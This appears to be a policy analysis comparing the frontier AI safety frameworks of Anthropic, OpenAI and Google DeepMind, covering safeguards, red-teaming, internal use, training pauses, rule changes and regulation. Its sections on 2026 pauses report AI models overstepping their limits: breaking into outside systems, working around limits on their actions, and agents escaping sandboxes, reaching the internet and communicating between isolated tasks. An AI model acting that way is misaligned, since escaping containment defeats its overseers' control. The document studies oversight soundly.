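| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse |
| 1 | The industry's usual safeguards, aimed at the dangerous capability, with periodic red-teaming |
| 2 | A safety case and a robustness target, which red-teaming must show the safeguards meet before release |
| 3 | High confidence that nobody can get at the capability at all |

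A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At level 2, Google DeepMind would decide in advance how many incidents it could accept, then work out how well the safeguards had to resist attack. It gave no figures, but the standard could be demanding. For example, if the limit is one successful misuse a year and the company expects 2,000 serious attempts a year, each attempt can have at most a 0.05% chance of success. For the company to be 95% confident of that, red-teamers as skilled as the real attackers would have to make about 6,000 independent attempts and fail every time.

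Level 2 is the most rigorous of these standards because it requires the company to write down how much misuse it will accept. For a biological weapon, even one incident may be too many, which is presumably why level 3 exists. But Google DeepMind called the technical means of reaching level 3 an open research problem. FSF 1.0 also did not require the company to use level 2 for any particular model.

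### Why a Medium score was hard to trust

OpenAI's method depends on the tests resembling real attacks. A model may refuse every question in a test but answer the same questions when someone translates them or disguises them as fiction. OpenAI planned to look for the "worst known case" both before and after adding safeguards, which would include the jailbreaks its staff knew about. If someone discovered a new jailbreak after release, the risk would rise but the published score would stay the same.

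OpenAI planned to monitor real misuse and update its scores, and it would have had to stop the deployment if a score rose to High. Unlike Anthropic, it suggested no time limit for fixing a jailbreak. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* that the system relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. A developer could game the post-mitigation score, for example, by training the model to refuse the kinds of question in the test.

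OpenAI counted removing dangerous material from the training data as a safeguard, but it also wanted a pre-mitigation score for the model without safeguards. If the material was removed before training, no version of the model without that safeguard exists. Staff could create one by fine-tuning the model on the removed material, but OpenAI didn't say whether they should.

Limiting a model to trusted users can greatly reduce the danger without changing the model's score on capability tests. Suppose one person in a million would seriously try to build a weapon with it. There would be about 100 such people among 100 million users, but probably none among 500 vetted researchers. OpenAI was therefore right to treat restricted access as a safeguard, but it set no standard for deciding whom to trust. Anthropic's RSP 2023 allowed such access only in limited cases, for vetted users whose beneficial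 work needed the dangerous capability, and gave the example of cancer research that required potentially harmful biology.

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the Medium rule as still in force. It listed usage policies, monitoring and enforcement among its safeguards. Like restricted access, these measures apply to users, so a test that only prompts the model will miss most of their effect.

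OpenAI's first real scorecards did little to test the rule. The one in GPT-4o's system card, a safety report published in August 2024, rated persuasion Medium, only just above Low, and the other three categories Low. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. For the framework's first 16 months, then, models passed because they were too weak to be very dangerous, so the scorecards gave little evidence that OpenAI could tell good safeguards from bad ones.

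### Use by the company's own staff

A company's staff may use a model for months before customers see it, often with fewer filters and more access to important computer systems. The risks include a dishonest employee and a model that does something nobody asked it to do.

RSP 2023 had the strongest rules on internal use. It applied Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment measures to outputs produced "externally or internally". Automated detection and 30-day record-keeping covered research, red-teaming and the use of a model's outputs to train other models. Staff had to respond promptly to alarms.

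OpenAI's limit of Medium risk applied only to release outside the company. If a model scored High for biological threats even with safeguards, OpenAI couldn't sell access to it but could let its own researchers use it every day. The company would have had to strengthen security, but not to make the model refuse dangerous requests or to check what staff asked for.

Google DeepMind's rules for internal use fell between those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Level 1 had no rule for internal use, although a model with a dangerous capability might need only that level. Level 2 called for "some protection" against inappropriate use by staff, such as automatic monitoring and records of large internal deployments. Level 3 called for tight restrictions.

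In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had got into external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, before any safeguards required only at release would have applied. OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other computers), network access and permissions.

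### Fine-tuning and open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Others keep the weights private but let customers fine-tune the model through an online service. Both practices let users weaken the safeguards, and a developer can't recall weights it has published.

In 2023, Anthropic required red-teamers to test every route by which people could use an ASL-3 model, including any fine-tuning service or published weights, and the model had to pass on all of them. Anthropic warned that passing might be "difficult or impossible" if it published the weights or let customers fine-tune without supervision. This came close to ruling out the open release of an ASL-3 model without formally banning it. For supervised fine-tuning, Anthropic already promised at ASL-2 to filter customers' training data and check that the model's refusals still worked afterwards.

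The other two companies had no separate rule for open weights. OpenAI fine-tuned models for its pre-mitigation tests, but it didn't explain how it would score a model that the public could also fine-tune. Google DeepMind applied its safeguards to a model's "descendants", which presumably includes fine-tuned versions. It would have had great difficulty meeting a level 2 robustness target for a model with published weights, since users could remove the safeguards it had tested.

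### From listed measures to results

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced most of its specific measures with seven criteria that its safeguards had to satisfy, so that it could change its methods as it learned more about what worked.

| Subject | RSP 2023 | RSP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Many dozens of expert hours expected per topic | Realistic attackers must be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently; no set hours or pass mark |
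| Records | At least 30 days | As long as necessary |
| New jailbreaks | Prompt fixes, for example within half the time to a possible catastrophe | Fixes fast enough to keep the system from meaningfully helping attackers |
| Use by staff | Same automated detection as for customers, plus records | Access controls and monitoring in place of intensive red-teaming |
| Telling other developers about weaknesses | Required, within legal and security limits | Not among the criteria |

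The new criteria were better in some ways. A hundred hours of unimaginative red-teaming would have counted towards the old standard, even if it proved little. Anthropic now also had to decide in advance what evidence would show that a released system was still within the accepted level of risk, and to review that evidence regularly.

It also required several layers of defence, each meant to catch what the others missed. If refusals stop 95% of attacks and a separate filter stops 95% of the rest, only 0.25% get through. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but a well-disguised request may get past both.

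The drawback of RSP 2024 was that outsiders had less to check. Under RSP 2023, an inspector could have counted the hours of red-teaming or asked to see last month's records. Under RSP 2024, the inspector would have to judge whether Anthropic had made a convincing argument. The loss was smaller than it looks from the table, because only the 30-day minimum was firm in RSP 2023. Anthropic had presented the red-teaming hours as an expectation and the time limit for fixes as an example.

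The baseline for judging safeguards also changed, though less obviously. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to use other companies' models to excuse the danger of its own. The new red-teaming criterion is whether the system greatly increases an attacker's abilities "relative to other available tools", and it does not exclude other companies' models from those tools. Anthropic still measured capabilities against the resources of 2023, but it could now judge its safeguards more leniently by counting rival models in the comparison.

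### How the companies handle safeguards now

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI replaced post-mitigation scores with a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protection against each and the risk that remains. For each safeguard, they choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. They can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access won't abuse it. This solves the old problem of how to score restricted access. But OpenAI doesn't set the required levels in the framework, so readers have to look for them in its reports on individual models.

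The same version covers some internal systems, including AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance what AI can do. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before staff use it on a large scale. A model rated High in biology needs misuse safeguards only before external release, so part of the 2023 gap remains. OpenAI also treats publishing weights or allowing fine-tuning as a new deployment if its earlier reports no longer apply. Its testers should fine-tune a model before OpenAI publishes the model's weights.

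OpenAI's rules for internal use have since expanded further. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some internal deployments where a model might get round human oversight. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

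Google DeepMind dropped its four deployment levels in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025. Safety cases, which had been one option in version 1.0, became its normal method, and a model that reaches a misuse threshold now needs one before general release. In version 3.0, seven months later, the company extended this approach to large internal deployments of models that reach its AI research thresholds.

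In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The filters that screen requests and answers must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This gives outsiders a clearer minimum than RSP 2024 did. Anthropic adds that it can't guarantee the protections will stop attackers who keep adapting.

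Anthropic's red-teaming has also moved far beyond dozens of expert hours. The company now pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it set a goal of matching the combined findings of the hundreds of participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that it had met this goal for biological weapons by October 2026, using an automated system that it compared with almost five months of outside attempts.

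In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that internal use of its models was more likely to cause catastrophic harm than external use, for the main kinds of misalignment it considered. The company reviews models before staff start using them, monitors that use and can block some actions. Its policy requires these reports to cover any internal model that does large-scale research entirely on its own. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

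In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If staff keep using such models during a pause like this, the rules for internal use matter more than those for release.

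## When did a framework require the company to stop?

A model may become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The company can then stop training it, stop releasing it, or both. Pausing training doesn't stop people from using a model that is already available, and delaying a release doesn't protect the weights from theft.

### Anthropic's procedure in 2023

Anthropic wrote the most detailed procedure. Under RSP 2023, it begins when a model sets off a warning test. If the company already has the security required at the next safety level, staff make sure it is active and carry on training. If not, they pause training and work out how dangerous the model is. What happens next depends on the situation:

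- The test was too cautious, and the model isn't close to the next level. Staff write new tests, and Anthropic amends the policy before training resumes.
- The model is close to the next level. Training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its security in place.
- The model passed the next level during training. Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security considers whether to delete them. Anthropic then investigates and changes the policy, for example to require more frequent tests.
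- The model is already in use, and staff discover that it can pass tests it had seemed to fail. Anthropic stops supplying it to new customers and checks whether any existing use is dangerous enough to count as an emergency.

Anthropic gave no standard for deciding when to delete a model. Deletion is the surest protection against theft, but it could destroy work that cost tens of millions of dollars, so the company would have strong reasons to look for an alternative.

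The rule for models already in use is much less strict. Existing customers keep their access, and even in an emergency Anthropic would add only the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving them responsibly. Anthropic reasoned that a model that passes a warning test is usually not yet dangerous, because of the safety buffer. But this rule applies only after staff have found that their tests underestimated the model, which is when the buffer is least reliable.

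Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said such pauses would be useful because they would be temporary and the company could resume training once it solved the safety problem, giving it a direct incentive to do so. Anthropic could also use its strongest permitted models to help develop the missing safeguards. But the same eagerness to resume training could lead a company to conclude that its test had been too cautious.

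### OpenAI's separate limits on release and development

OpenAI's beta framework based both its limits on the risk that remained after safeguards. The company could release a model only if that risk was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if the risk was High or lower.

Both limits apply to a model's post-mitigation score rather than its underlying abilities, so a model with Critical abilities could stay in training as long as its safeguards brought that score down to High.

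OpenAI also exempted "safety-enhancing development" from the limit. This makes sense because staff may have to train a dangerous model further to make it safer. But OpenAI didn't explain how to tell such work from "capabilities-enhancing development", which it would continue only if it was reasonably assured that the work was safe. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably could make it both easier to control and more useful to an attacker.

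OpenAI's framework gives an example of how a halt might begin. A model is forecast to reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, so staff ask for an urgent review, and the company's safety advisers and chief executive accept the forecast. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has safeguards that will keep the remaining risk at High or below, and it strengthens security against the new kinds of thieves the model may attract. Staff repeat the tests every month, and outside auditors confirm the result before any development that would take the model to Critical.

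This example is stricter than the rule it illustrates. The rule requires safeguards by the time a model reaches Critical, so training could continue for most of the six months. In the example, the forecast alone is enough to require a stop. But the auditors' check applies only to development that would take the model to Critical, which suggests less risky training might continue in the meantime. OpenAI called pausing a "last resort", so it would have had reason to prefer the later stopping point.

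### Google DeepMind's alternative to a halt

If a model passed an early warning test before the safeguards were ready, FSF 1.0 let Google DeepMind choose between a hold and further protocols, such as a more precise test. A more precise test is reasonable because it might show that training can safely continue. Anthropic also allowed for that possibility, but Google DeepMind could keep training while its staff wrote the new test, whereas Anthropic would pause training before checking and could resume only after amending its published policy.

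Whichever option it chose, Google DeepMind had to have "appropriate" security in place before any model reached a Critical Capability Level, and "appropriate" deployment safeguards before any model at that level went into use. Because the company hadn't yet decided which safeguards were appropriate, staff would have had no fixed standard for ending a hold. FSF 1.0 also has no procedure for a model that has already passed a threshold in training.

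### Interim measures in RSP 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic added a step between finding that a model was dangerous and withdrawing it. If the company couldn't put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, its leaders could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were faster or simpler. These could include blocking some of the model's answers, switching to a weaker model for a risky subject, making the monitoring more sensitive, or storing the weights on an isolated network built only for that purpose. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least.

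Anthropic would take stronger action only if interim measures couldn't reduce the risk enough. It would then replace a model in use with one below the threshold, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It expected to need these steps rarely, but RSP 2024 required it to delete weights that it couldn't adequately protect. In 2023, Anthropic's leaders only had to consider deletion.

The rule on training is stricter than the rule on use. If Anthropic has a model that needs ASL-3 security but hasn't yet put that security in place, it can't train another model to the same level of effective compute or beyond. For example, if it started a 100-day run at constant speed to produce a model with four times the first model's effective compute, it would have to pause on about day 25. The pause would end once ASL-3 security was in place and Anthropic had established that it was sufficient for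 the new model. Anthropic didn't say that interim measures could end the pause, but it did say that training could resume without the ASL-3 deployment safeguards.

| | RSP 2023 | Preparedness Framework (beta) | FSF 1.0 | RSP 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When training stops | A model sets off a warning test and the next level's security isn't ready | Risk after safeguards is above High, or a forecast shows that it will be | Possibly when a model passes an early warning test and security isn't ready | A new model matches one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security isn't ready |
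| When release stops | The safeguards for the model's level aren't ready | Risk after safeguards is above Medium | Possibly when a model passes an early warning test and deployment safeguards aren't ready | Neither ASL-3 safeguards nor interim measures are adequate |
| What restarts training | The next level is defined and its security is in place, or the test proves too cautious | Safeguards bring the risk down to High | "Appropriate" security, not yet specified | ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient |
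| What happens to weights that can't safely be kept | Lockdown and possible deletion | No specific rule | No specific rule | Deletion if interim security isn't enough |

### Paying for a pause

A company that needs income from its next model may find a long pause hard to afford. In RSP 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training or wait a long time to release a trained model. Its partners would keep access to existing models in the meantime, which would also bring in some income. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made no such promise in their frameworks.

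Anthropic's promise to be able to afford a pause didn't specify how long a pause or how much money it would set aside, so outsiders couldn't have checked whether the company was keeping it. RSP 2024 leaves out the promise, and Anthropic didn't mention the removal in its changelog. The company promised instead to warn "internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen and to rehearse emergencies, including a pause in training, which helps staff stop quickly but doesn't cover the cost of the lost time.

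### OpenAI's halts in 2026

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have reported stopping a training run because a model reached a capability threshold. Anthropic announced no pause in training when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI halted work several times in 2026, for a mixture of reasons.

In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. In a separate post that month, OpenAI described pausing its staff's use of a new model after incidents in which the model worked around limits on its actions. Both pauses were prompted by what the models had done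 rather than by capability test scores.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the two-week pause. According to Axios, the company had first disclosed a pause in some work after its finding about Astra, and it stressed that the new safety measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach.

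The hold on Astra research is a clearer case. OpenAI required its strictest security for that work because the model might be Critical, and a significant number of projects stayed paused until they could meet the new standard. This is the closest any of the three companies has come to the kind of halt described in the first frameworks. It is also consistent with the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which requires adequate safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Safety and alignment projects had priority in moving to the more secure systems, much as the beta framework had exempted work that made models safer. But OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, so the written rules explain only part of the slowdown.

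A containment failure caused the next pause. On 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quoted OpenAI as explaining that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

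Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked the decision to stop training to different incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. OpenAI's account is more specific and better explains why the company stopped. OpenAI had confirmed Astra's Critical rating almost three weeks before the decision, so the rating can't have been the immediate trigger. It may have mattered indirectly, because a Critical model needs working safeguards during development and one of OpenAI's safeguards had just failed.

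Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further. It later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the resumption on 24 October, a day after the company described its new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained that it had moved this work into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. The attacking agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks.

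OpenAI now also has a procedure for stopping work because of a model's behaviour. Its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The procedure covers a danger that capability thresholds can miss, because a model can do harm without having gained a new ability since its last test.

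Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In November it paused general releases in much the same circumstances in which its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy would have required a delay, but by then it had withdrawn its original promise to pause.

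## How firmly did each company commit itself?

No law obliged Anthropic to keep its promise to pause, so the company could withdraw it. The strength of such a promise depends on how it is worded, how precise it is, how easily the company can change it, and whether anyone outside the company can punish a breach. All three companies faced almost no outside enforcement in 2023 and 2024, but their promises differed considerably in the other three respects.

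### What the verbs promised

Anthropic used the strongest language. It called RSP 2023 a "public commitment", put the word "commitments" in four of the policy's main headings, and expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". OpenAI used the phrase "we commit to" once in its beta framework, in the rule on Critical risk. Google DeepMind didn't use the word "commit" in FSF 1.0.

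| Subject | RSP 2023 | Preparedness Framework (beta) | FSF 1.0 | RSP 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text itself | "public commitment" | "living document" | "exploratory" | "public commitment" |
| Regular tests | "will conduct" | "will be running" | "are aiming to evaluate" | "will routinely test" |
| Security | "commit to ensuring" | "will ensure", by steps it "might require" | Levels that "may be applied" | "must meet" the ASL-3 standard |
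| Release | "commitment not to deploy" before successful red-teaming | Only models at Medium or below "can be deployed" | "would put on hold", or add protocols | "may deploy" if the model meets the conditions |
| Training | "commit to pause" | Only models at High or below "can be developed further" | "would put on hold", or add protocols | "will pause" |

OpenAI's rule on release sounds as absolute as anything Anthropic wrote, but elsewhere in the same document OpenAI says it is "aiming to keep" risk after safeguards at Medium or below, and describes this aim as one of its baseline commitments. If a critic accused OpenAI of breaking the release rule, the company could cite this weaker wording in its defence. OpenAI's worked examples also qualify their promise of outside audits, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

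Google DeepMind's verbs are weaker but more consistent. Its "would" may not mean much, since people often use the word for things that haven't happened yet. The promise is weakened more by the fact that Google DeepMind can choose between a hold and "additional protocols".

RSP 2024 mostly says "will" where RSP 2023 said "commit to". An ordinary reader would take either as a promise, so this change matters less than the numbers and named measures that Anthropic removed at the same time.

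### Precise promises and vague ones

Anthropic had to admit to its three-day delay in testing because RSP 2023 set a fixed limit. Google DeepMind was only "aiming" to keep to its schedule, so a similar delay would not have broken its commitment. Vague promises like this also put little pressure on staff when a safety deadline gets in the way of a product.

Anthropic's later experience supports the case for precision. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic said the earlier policy had pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests and answers, because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but it did activate the filters in May 2025.

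A company that makes precise commitments may commit itself to the wrong thing. Anthropic decided within 13 months that its replication trigger was too strict and that testing every three months left too little time for better tests. It also dropped a rule about spending 1% of training compute on elicitation because, it said, new research can make specific methods outdated. A company in this position must either keep a bad rule or change it and look unreliable. It may also be tempted to make future rules easy to satisfy. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

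OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reasonable grounds for caution, since OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and Google DeepMind based its framework on preliminary research. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz was "very happy" that the document was a beta version and open to revision, but found it very vague in several places. These views are compatible, because a company can state exactly what it will do today and still have a public procedure for revising those commitments. RSP 2023 came closest to doing both.

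A precisely worded commitment is also less useful when nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before such studies ended. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway in these cases, but a less careful company could have used the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

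### How easily could they change the rules?

Under RSP 2023, Anthropic's board had to approve any change, and the company had to publish it before it took effect. OpenAI's beta framework made changes easier. A team could propose one in a report to the company's safety advisers, and the proposal then followed the same route as a change to a model's risk score. OpenAI's leaders made the decision, and the board could overrule them. In principle, the leaders could have responded to an unwelcome High score by changing the definition of High. OpenAI didn't promise to publish changes before they took effect. Google DeepMind said it would publish "substantive revisions as appropriate".

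Anthropic's rules did not prevent frequent changes to its framework. Version 1.0 lasted almost 13 months, but version 3.0 lasted only 37 days. By the end of May 2026, the company had published eight versions. It does provide marked-up copies showing what changed in most of the recent versions.

Anthropic changed its policy twice in 2025 shortly before it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. On 31 March it dropped a 2023 promise to define each safety level before training models that reached the previous one, explaining that dangerous abilities don't naturally fall into neat levels. The timing looks bad because the promise was about to matter for the first time, but the same update did much of the promised work. It added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes and described which abilities would need more than ASL-3 protection.

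The second change, on 14 May, excluded more insiders from the security standard. Anthropic argued that the main weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible. It also thought the few employees who could steal the weights added little to the risk. This is a real argument about the threat, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it long before the standard was due to apply.

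### Exceptions for emergencies and rivals

A company can also write exceptions into its rules, so that it can relax them without breaking them.

| Text | When the exception applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 2023 | A reckless actor, such as a rogue state, is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case publicly |
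| RSP 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of this |

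Anthropic's exception became much broader in a year. The 2023 version was for something close to a wartime emergency. The 2024 version could apply in ordinary commercial competition if a rival was careless with a sufficiently dangerous model, because Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first, but the board would probably still have had to approve the exception, since it appeared in a footnote to the rules on policy changes. A separate footnote let the chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy decide the meaning of any unintentionally ambiguous rule.

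OpenAI's beta framework and Google DeepMind's FSF 1.0 had no exception for rivals, but the companies had little need for one. OpenAI's leaders could make decisions without waiting for the safety advisers, and Google DeepMind hadn't yet decided which safeguards its thresholds required.

OpenAI's 2025 clause has better limits than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which set no minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 10 on some scale and a rival's score 4. OpenAI could go down to 5, but no further. A rival with the same clause couldn't respond by relaxing its own safeguards, because OpenAI's would still be better. Two companies with this clause therefore couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but the least careful developer could still pull everyone else close to its own level.

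Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk". The new policy divided AI safety and security experts. The exception could cover Critical models, as Fortune said, but the comparison overstates the change. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with High or even Critical abilities if safeguards reduced the risk to medium or below. The new clause weakens the policy by letting OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires, but it doesn't let the company release such a model without any.

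### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause applied regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it in version 3.0 of its policy with promises that mostly depend on other companies' actions. The new promises cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one year.

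If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is close to having such a model can make that argument, it will delay as long as necessary to match their protection. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

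These promises leave out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor whose safeguards are weak or unproven. Even if most competitors are careful, the condition for matching them may be hard to satisfy. Suppose that four have such models and that each has an 80% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of its safety. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four do is

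0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Under version 3.0, uncertainty about competitors can mean that Anthropic has no duty to delay, whereas RSP 2024 called for stronger safeguards when a model's abilities were uncertain.

Anthropic's main argument was that society's safety depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. It also said one company might be unable to provide some of the protection needed at higher levels, and cited RAND's finding that nobody could yet achieve the highest security level. The company also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to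 Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

The point about impossible security is strong, because a promise to pause until an impossible requirement is met is a promise to stop indefinitely. Competition explains the change of mind less well, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and RSP 2023 expressly denied that the dangers of competitors' models could excuse the dangers of Anthropic's own. A promise to pause is also most useful when competition gives a company a reason not to pause, since without such a reason the company wouldn't need the promise.

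Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic could reply that it had always reserved the right to amend the policy. But in 2023 it had told readers that most amendments would be "incremental", such as adding a safety level, and it envisaged a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic said the situation it feared, in which careful companies pause and careless ones carry on, hadn't yet arisen. Anthropic was entitled to amend the policy, but people who had relied on its description of how it would do so had good reason to feel misled.

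Version 3.0 commits Anthropic more firmly to reporting than to safeguards. Anthropic says it "will" publish regular Risk Reports and admit in them when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models pose similar ones. The goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements, are "not hard commitments", though the company promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. Not lowering a goal for that reason is a sensible standard for judging any amendment, and the withdrawal of the pause promise only partly meets it. Anthropic had learned that some requirements might be unachievable, but it could still have kept the pause promise, although doing so would have required a large sacrifice.

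Mowshowitz also reported that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Anthropic's pause in general releases in November 2026 is evidence against that prediction, but it doesn't restore the old promise, because Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has a rule as blunt as Anthropic's original one. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But the rule appears in a column of "safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI didn't say where it would specify the safeguards or in how much detail. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

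Astra arrived before OpenAI had finished rewriting the framework, work that Axios reported was still under way in mid-August 2026. eWeek reported that OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. This explanation is only partly convincing, because OpenAI had already rewritten the framework in April 2025 and included a threshold for that ability.

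OpenAI set out its safeguards for Critical abilities in a separate announcement on 1 September, when it confirmed Astra's rating. The framework doesn't say that it must contain the safeguards itself, so the announcement and the hold on Astra research may technically satisfy the rule. But companies write such rules in advance to avoid settling them under commercial pressure, and OpenAI was settling these safeguards with a model almost ready for release.

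OpenAI's language about training was still cautious at the end of that month. It proposed safety documentation for frontier training runs but wrote only that this "should be required", which leaves open who would require it. It offered "initial guidelines" that it expected to change, and said it was working on a framework to codify them.

### What the law can enforce

None of the first frameworks had legal force of its own. General laws in the United States and Europe prohibit companies from misleading customers and investors, so a company that advertised its framework while secretly ignoring it might have faced legal action. Those laws did little to stop a company from openly changing its framework. They also made cautious wording safer, because a company that sincerely says it "aims" to test its models hasn't lied if it fails to.

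Governments later built on the frameworks. GovAI describes them as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show its compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed. Under the code, a company writes a safety framework and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable under the framework's criteria. This is the closest the law comes to the promise that Anthropic withdrew, although each company sets those criteria itself.

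California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers. Companies must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million per violation.

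New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, and a smaller share for larger companies. A long delay to an important model could cost far more than the fine, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

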